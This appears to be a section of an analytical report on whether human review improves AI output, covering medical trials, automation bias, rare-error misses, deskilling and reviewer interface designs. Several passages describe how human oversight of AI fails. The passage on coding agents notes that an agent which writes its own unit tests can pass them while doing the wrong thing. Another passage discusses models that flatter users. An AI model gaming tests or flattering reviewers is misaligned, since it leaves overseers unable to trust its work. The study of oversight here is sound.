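All these corrections rely on the human verdict being correct. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the expert labels, and that accurate labels may be impossible to get in some settings. Baumann and colleagues removed cases on which annotators disagreed, but accept that the remaining labels contain errors and that their risk figures could be too high or too low.

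Suppose the company's auditors are no better than its reviewers, who catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of sound answers. They would correctly reject 4% of all answers, out of the 5% that are wrong, and wrongly reject another 1.9%, so the measured error rate would be 5.9%. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias. After ten weeks and 4,000 audited answers, the company would report 5.9% plus or minus 0.7 points, a range that excludes the true 5%. If it knew the auditors' error rates, it could correct for them with the same formula as for a language-model judge, but measuring those rates would require a still more careful check or errors planted on purpose.

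Mistakes that auditors share with the checker are harder to notice. In the company's sample, the auditors found two errors that the checker missed. If the auditors had missed them too, they would have disagreed with the checker less often, and prediction-powered inference would have given a less accurate estimate with a narrower margin, 4.5% with a margin of 1.1 points instead of 5% with a margin of 1.3. Auditors should therefore judge each answer before they learn whether the checker flagged it.

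## Does a person with a machine's output do better than either alone?

The company can audit answers before and after review to find out whether its reviewers improve them. It also has to decide what to compare the result with. Augmentation means that a person with a machine does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone.

Suppose the company's staff get 90% of answers right without help, while the machine gets 95%. If staff who work from the machine's drafts get 93% right, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the company would make fewer errors by sending out the drafts unread. If they get 97% right, there is both augmentation and synergy.

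### When a reviewer improves a good machine

Let *a* be the machine's chance of being right. The reviewer corrects a share *p* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *q* of the right ones. After review, the accuracy is

*a* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*) × *p*.

The reviewer adds (1 − *a*) × *p* and takes away *a* × *q*, so accuracy rises only if

*p*/*q* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. At 95% accuracy there are 19, so the reviewer has 19 chances to do harm for every chance to do good. For a reviewer who corrects 80% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, *p*/*q* is 40:

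| Machine's accuracy | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy after this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 94.4% |
| 90% | 9 | 96.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 97.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 97.8% |

This reviewer stops improving the results once the machine is about 97.6% accurate. At 99% accuracy, the machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers. The reviewer corrects 80 of them but changes 198 correct answers to wrong ones.

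These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **A rejected right answer ends up wrong, and a rejected wrong one ends up right.** If reviewers instead rewrite whatever they reject, and 90% of all rewrites are right, they correct 72% of the wrong answers and spoil only 0.2% of the right ones. Review then raises 99% accuracy to 99.5%.
- **Both mistakes cost the same.** If a missed error does three times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the left-hand side becomes 3*p*/*q*. For this reviewer that is 120, so review does more good than harm even at 99%.
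- **The reviewer stays the same as the machine improves.** The errors of a better machine may be harder to spot, and people may pay less attention when errors are rare. Either would lower *p*.

The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. Ferrario and colleagues similarly object that synergy counts any gain in accuracy, however small it is or however many resources it takes. An overall gain can also hide a loss in one group of cases. For example, reviewers might improve most answers but make many of those about refunds worse.

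### The 2024 meta-analysis

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes because many of them tested several conditions or measured performance in several ways.

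To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. The average *g* was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points more than people alone, but 2.3 points less than either people alone or AI alone, whichever scored higher.

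The synergy figure may be slightly too low, because the better of two measured averages is more likely to have benefited from luck. More importantly, the results varied widely. For synergy, *I*², which estimates the share of variation between results that is not due to sampling error, was 97.7%. The average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a particular workplace.

Much depended on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with an average *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, with an average of −0.54. Two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

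| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To improve on the AI's accuracy in either task, people had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right ones. In the bird task, accuracy rose from the AI's 73% to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In the hotel review task, they spoiled more answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at judging when to trust it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that combinations work best when each party does what it is better at.

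Average synergy also varied with the type of task, from −0.27 when people chose between fixed options to 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and is not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two is significant. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but this estimate is far too uncertain to show a benefit.

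Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments predate today's language models and that many used simple classifiers. The averages may therefore not apply to people working with current systems.

### AutoAnalysis

A successor by the same three researchers covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, present a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. The run of October 26, 2026 gave these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

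| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (*g*) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy (*g*) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two sets of studies show the same pattern even though they hardly overlap. But only 54 of the 451 experiments in AutoAnalysis measured the AI alone, so for the rest nobody can tell whether the AI would have done better without the person. The 54 may also be unusual, for instance if researchers are more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. Leaving out eight experiments with extreme results shrank the synergy figure to −0.20. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go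 unpublished.

Results again varied widely, with an *I*² above 92% for both measures. AutoAnalysis looked for features that went with better results:

- **Division of labour.** Augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI handled different parts of the task.
- **Explanations.** Augmentation was higher when the AI explained its output. The 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.
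- **Relative ability.** People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were.

These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance. Some features also tend to occur together. If experiments with a division of labour tend to use more suitable tasks, for example, the tasks could explain the better results. Only an experiment that varies one feature at a time can separate these causes.

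The method has its own risks. The agents followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 after looking for the full papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 per stage. The model's decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data.

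Even if the checking model never missed a mistake, finding none in a sample of 30 papers would be consistent with mistakes in up to about 10% of all the papers. The checking model may also make the same mistakes as the agents, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for larger, independent audits.

### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

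Averages can't explain why people assisted by an AI that outperforms them fail to match it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to find out why, in which 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some judged the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the earlier ones.

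Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. That opinion can be wrong. The AI matched the specialists' opinion better than 78% of the radiologists did, even though the specialists saw the clinical history and the AI did not.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Readings with AI also took about 4% longer.

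To describe how the radiologists changed their minds, the researchers used a formula based on log odds. The odds of an illness are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and taking logarithms lets pieces of evidence be added together:

log odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds without AI.

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own reading (*d*), and would count as the AI's evidence only what it adds to that reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect.

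The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60% while the AI estimates 30%. The AI's estimate is a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs if the AI normally gives a much higher figure when an X-ray looks this suspicious and the patient is ill. A radiologist who treats the two as independent would instead take the 30% as support for the diagnosis, because it is three times the usual rate.

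In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence would move the radiologist's estimate in the opposite direction from combining the prediction correctly with the radiologist's own reading. AI assistance made the radiologists less accurate in these cases. Too little trust in the AI could not alone explain this, because a person who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough still becomes more accurate.

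Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, based on how the radiologists had behaved. The best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Even when a missed illness was treated as very harmful, radiologists took part in only about half of the cases, mostly without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2023, and it used an AI image classifier published in 2019. A newer system might change the best division of cases. The experiment also doesn't show whether radiologists would learn to use the predictions better with more practice.

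### Physicians with language models

A language model can discuss a case in addition to giving a probability, which might make its advice easier to use. An early trial found little benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

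The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which, as Sánchez notes, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the researchers had carefully refined its prompt, while the physicians wrote their own.

GPT-4 did help physicians with patient management, a task with no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to the model raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. That review warns against concluding that language models are better for treatment decisions than for diagnosis, since the trials also differed in their cases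 and scoring.

Newer trials have found larger gains in diagnosis. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Those in the AI group first gave their own answer, then saw a suggestion prepared by GPT-5 and could revise it. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Bentegeac and colleagues compare their results with those of Goh and of a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested two ways of working with a model:

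| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In each trial, physicians with the model still scored below the model alone.

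In 178 cases in the kidney trial, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Participants therefore lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Their final accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 77.1% for the model alone, so they must have ended with wrong answers in at least a quarter of the cases it got right, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

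Before seeing any suggestion, the AI group got only 25.4% right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The AI group may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming, or the difference may be due to chance. The AI group's final lead of about 20 points is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within that group. The comparison is harder to interpret because the group without AI had no other reference sources, unlike the physicians in Goh's trial.

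Not everyone benefits equally, and some trials find no clear benefit. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, less experienced physicians gained most, while the gain for expert specialists was not statistically significant. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference in benefit between levels of experience, but their trial was too small to rule one out. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiology scores were 5.0 and 2.5 points higher with two forms of advice, but neither difference was statistically significant.

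### When the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't

Written cases are a poor test of what a physician adds in practice. Someone has already examined the patient and summarised the relevant facts, so the model starts with almost everything the physician knows. With a real patient, the reviewer may be able to ask questions or recall an earlier visit. Defenders of human review can therefore argue that average losses in laboratory tasks don't show whether review helps when the reviewer has information the machine lacks.

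The condition for useful review supports this argument. Suppose the company's machine is 99% accurate but can't see customers' account records. The reviewers can see them, and they change an answer only when the record contradicts it. If they correct half of the errors and spoil one right answer in 1,000, *p*/*q* is 500, and accuracy rises to 99.4%. They correct fewer errors than the reviewer who catches 80%, but they also spoil far fewer right answers.

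In the radiology experiment, only the radiologists saw the clinical history, and seeing it brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. Among patients with similar AI predictions, the radiologists' own readings also helped to predict those verdicts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its prediction and the radiologist's opinion scored 0.88.

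But the radiologists did not achieve that gain when they combined the information themselves. Seeing the AI's prediction had about the same effect with the history as without it. So the argument is right that people can contribute something the machine lacks, but they need more than extra information to know when to overrule it. A formula like Kerrigan and colleagues' might make better use of what the company's reviewers know.

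Evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. Stable mortality is reassuring but too broad a measure to show whether individual diagnoses improved. The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped questioning it.

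## Why reviewers miss machine errors

Rejection rates alone can't show whether reviewers are missing errors, because agreeing with a machine leaves the same record whether the reviewer is right or wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that whether a person catches an error depends on how easy it is to detect and how able the person is to identify it. Working with a machine can affect both.

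### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, or overlook a failing one because no light came on. Sánchez notes that researchers first described the bias in aviation, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both forms in simulated cockpits.

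One reason for the bias is that accepting the machine's answer saves effort, which is tempting when the machine is usually right. Another is anchoring, in which people who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust it too little.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how far wrong suggestions could mislead radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. The Radiological Society of North America gives the group sizes in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023):

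| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the last two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Sánchez adds that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the result. He takes the experiment as evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often they do in practice.

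*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made a more direct comparison by having nine readers look for bulges in blood vessels on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a bulge that was not there, the number of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience may give much better protection on some tasks than Dratsch's results suggest, although 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a small effect on very experienced readers.

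People can also be misled when a machine flags nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancer cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy cases the AI wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that a reader can check a mark by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole image to check that the AI missed nothing.

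Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly shorter and fewer fixations (0.44 per second instead of 0.47) on the cases with missed cancers. These changes are small compared with the loss of almost half the readers' sensitivity. The readers may often have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The experiment was small, and its test set contained far more cancers and AI mistakes than ordinary screening does.

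Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally.

People don't always follow a machine too readily. In the kidney trial, participants almost never gave up a correct first answer after a bad suggestion. They had answered before seeing the suggestion, whereas Dratsch's radiologists answered with the suggestion available. Anchoring would explain the different results, though the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

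### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the results of a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. People missed 7% of the targets when a target was present half the time, and 30% when it was present only 1% of the time.

In some laboratory experiments, untrained people miss 40% or more of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The paper also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not explain all of these misses, since some targets are also hard to see. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that rarity itself affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers notice road hazards less often when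 hazards are rare.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People who almost never find anything may stop searching sooner, or they may need a stronger signal before they respond to an item. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* favours the second explanation for moving displays. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials.

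A reviewer might let an error through by stopping halfway through an answer, noticing an odd figure but letting it pass, or reading to the end without paying attention. The experiments used visual search, so the size of the effect in reading text is less certain.

A better machine makes its errors rarer. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot, because the obvious ones are often the easiest to eliminate. Suppose the company's 500 weekly errors consist of 400 obvious ones, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 40%. A better machine leaves 20 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones:

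| | Old machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors caught | 360 of 400 | 18 of 20 |
| Subtle errors caught | 40 of 100 | 12 of 30 |
| Share of all errors caught | 80% | 60% |
| Hours of reading per error caught | 1.25 | 16.7 |

The reviewers are just as good at spotting each kind of error as before, but they catch a smaller share of the total. If the rarity of errors also made them less attentive and they missed 30 errors instead of 20, each caught error would take 25 hours of reading. Customers would still be better off, since 30 errors would reach them instead of 100. But review would account for much less of that improvement, and the reviewers' wrong rejections could more easily outweigh its benefit.

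Sorting cases by risk changes how common errors are in each reviewer's queue. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists may unknowingly shift their threshold for flagging an abnormality when their reading lists contain more cancers than usual. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only risky answers might become too quick to reject sound ones, while one who spot-checks low-risk answers might miss more errors.

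### Fluent output

When people write, polish is often a sign of care. Suppose a company's staff used to write its answers and got 5% of them wrong. If 90% of the right answers were well written but only 30% of the wrong ones were, then 1.7% of the well-written answers were wrong, compared with 27% of the badly written ones. Reviewers could reasonably skim the well-written answers and concentrate on the others. But if a language model writes every answer well and also gets 5% wrong, then 5% of the well-written answers are wrong, about three times as many as reviewers have learned to expect.

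*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A citation helps readers check an answer only if they open it and check whether it supports the claim.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change programs in many steps. The developers assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks of small parts of a program. They also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Passing tests is better evidence of correctness than good prose, but a test detects only the faults it covers. If an agent misunderstands a request and also writes the tests, its code can pass them all and still do the wrong thing.

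Wrong advice from a language model can mislead even trained physicians. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some could consult ordinary model suggestions on six written cases, while others received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six. The physicians who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the course helped.

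The trial varied the accuracy of the advice but not the quality of its writing, so it can't show how much of the harm came from fluency. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. He suggests that errors in text may also be hard to catch because checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can quickly check a marked area on an image. If he is right, reviewers would miss many errors even in badly written answers.

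### Loss of skill and awareness

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators poorly prepared to step in when it fails. The machine takes over the routine work through which operators practise their skills and keep track of what is happening. When something goes wrong, they face an unusual problem with less practice and less knowledge of the situation than if they had been doing the work themselves.

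Researchers call knowledge of the current situation "situation awareness". People can lose it much faster than they lose a skill. For example, a reviewer who no longer talks to customers may not know about this week's delivery delays, and may therefore approve an answer that promises a parcel by Friday. A reviewer would probably take much longer to forget how to interpret a complicated contract.

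The best-known evidence of such a decline with modern AI comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

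Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

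The doctors did not choose which days they used AI, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomized, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have spent less time on each one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. She also suspects that differences between the patients remained after the adjustment. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

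Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before its introduction. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The average number per examination of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

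| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last columns were not statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

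The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary decline would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, especially since the Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and the study covered only a few months.

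The Norwegian trial also tested whether AI helps people learn. The inexperienced doctors found more growths while using it, but showed no significant lasting improvement after they stopped. They were also gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI.

Evidence from writing is weaker. Zhou cites a 2025 preprint in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who wrote without AI. Less activity during the task does not by itself show that people write or think less well later, because a tool that does part of the work might reduce activity without causing lasting harm.

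### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these causes into a broader argument about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and often ask for permission along the way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Users move from doing a task to approving what an agent does.
2. After many requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve.
3. They get less practice, so their skill and critical judgement decline, and they lose track of what the agent is doing.
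4. They catch fewer errors, especially in rare or unfamiliar situations.
5. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate systems. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training rewards confident, simplified output, which makes errors even harder to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for the parts of this argument varies:

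| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong output | Dratsch and colleagues and other medical experiments | Measured, but not with agents |
| People miss more errors when errors are rare | Visual search experiments | Measured for images, inferred for text and code |
| Repeated approval reduces attention | Largely users' own accounts | Weakly supported |
| Using AI reduces unaided skill | The two colonoscopy studies | Measured, with conflicting results |
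| Careless approvals train systems whose errors are harder to see | Research on models that flatter users | Inferred |

Mitchell and colleagues support the training loop, which they describe as a potential one, with research showing that some models validate users more often than other people do, and that users prefer and trust these models. This research shows that approval can be a poor measure of quality, but not that any model has learned to take advantage of tired reviewers.

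The argument also applies evidence about people who use an AI to people who oversee one. The Polish doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves, with or without a program that marked growths. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets much less practice at the task, so their skills might decline further. But reviewing gives them practice at finding errors, which may be the skill that matters most. To test this, researchers would have to compare people who oversee agents with people who keep doing the work themselves, over a period of months.

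Other results suggest that reviewers do not inevitably come to agree with the machine. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment and the doctors in the kidney trial tended to give the AI's advice too little weight. The MASAI trial shows that people can perform well with a machine's help in a large, real programme, though it does not rule out a loss of skill, because it did not test how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards.

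Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize and follow as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but this shows only that adapting may be harder. Their evidence for a continuing decline is mainly self-reports and the essay study.

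The argument may apply most strongly to people who never learned to do the task without a machine. Mitchell and colleagues warn that they may not develop the knowledge to step in when the machine fails. Neither colonoscopy study tested this, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The company's current reviewers may remember how to answer customers themselves, but anyone hired after the machine takes over may have to judge answers without ever having written one.

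## Ways to help reviewers catch errors

An organisation can change when reviewers see a machine's answer, what they see alongside it and how their work is organised, though it can't stop them from anchoring on the answer or losing attention. Whether a change works depends on both the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch and the share of right ones they reject. Reviewers who merely become more suspicious catch more errors but also reject more right answers, so a higher catch rate is not enough to show that the change worked.

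### Answering before seeing the machine's output

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure that makes people think about a decision instead of accepting the first answer available. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three:

- **Answer first.** The person decides alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change their mind.
- **Wait.** The suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
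- **On request.** The suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button.

The researchers showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals. For each one, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. The AI was a simulation, set to be right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and a further group worked without AI. For finding the ingredient, the results were:

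| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of AI mistakes that people corrected. But on the meals the AI got wrong, participants using these designs still did much worse than those who had no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a pause.

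Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but this difference was significant only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. This group also benefited most from forcing, which reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 77% to 57%. The drop among the other participants, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked least, so an employer who chooses a review tool based on reviewers' preferences may choose badly.

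Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's output works better for short verdicts than for long texts. If the company's reviewers had to write each reply before reading the machine's, the machine would save them no time. They could instead read the customer's question and note the main point of the right answer, such as "no refund, past 30 days". At 30 seconds per question, this would add about 83 hours to the 500 that full review takes.

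Answering first may also make people too attached to their own answers. In the kidney trial, physicians answered first and then rejected more than half of the correct suggestions that could have fixed a mistake. A company whose machine is much better than its reviewers could lose accuracy this way.

### Explanations

Explanations should help reviewers notice when an AI's reasons for an answer are bad. In many early experiments, however, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so explanations could raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) therefore used AIs that were about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants.

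Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the recommended answer. Participants needed more than 90% accuracy to earn a bonus on the review tasks, so copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, was not enough.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without the AI's help, 89% when they saw its recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, which raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it on the beer reviews and law questions when the AI was wrong.

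For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious and participants had learned to be careful. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's own. About three in ten of the participants who mentioned using the highlights said they used them to read faster. Skimming from one highlight to the next saves time, but readers can miss text that contradicts the highlights.

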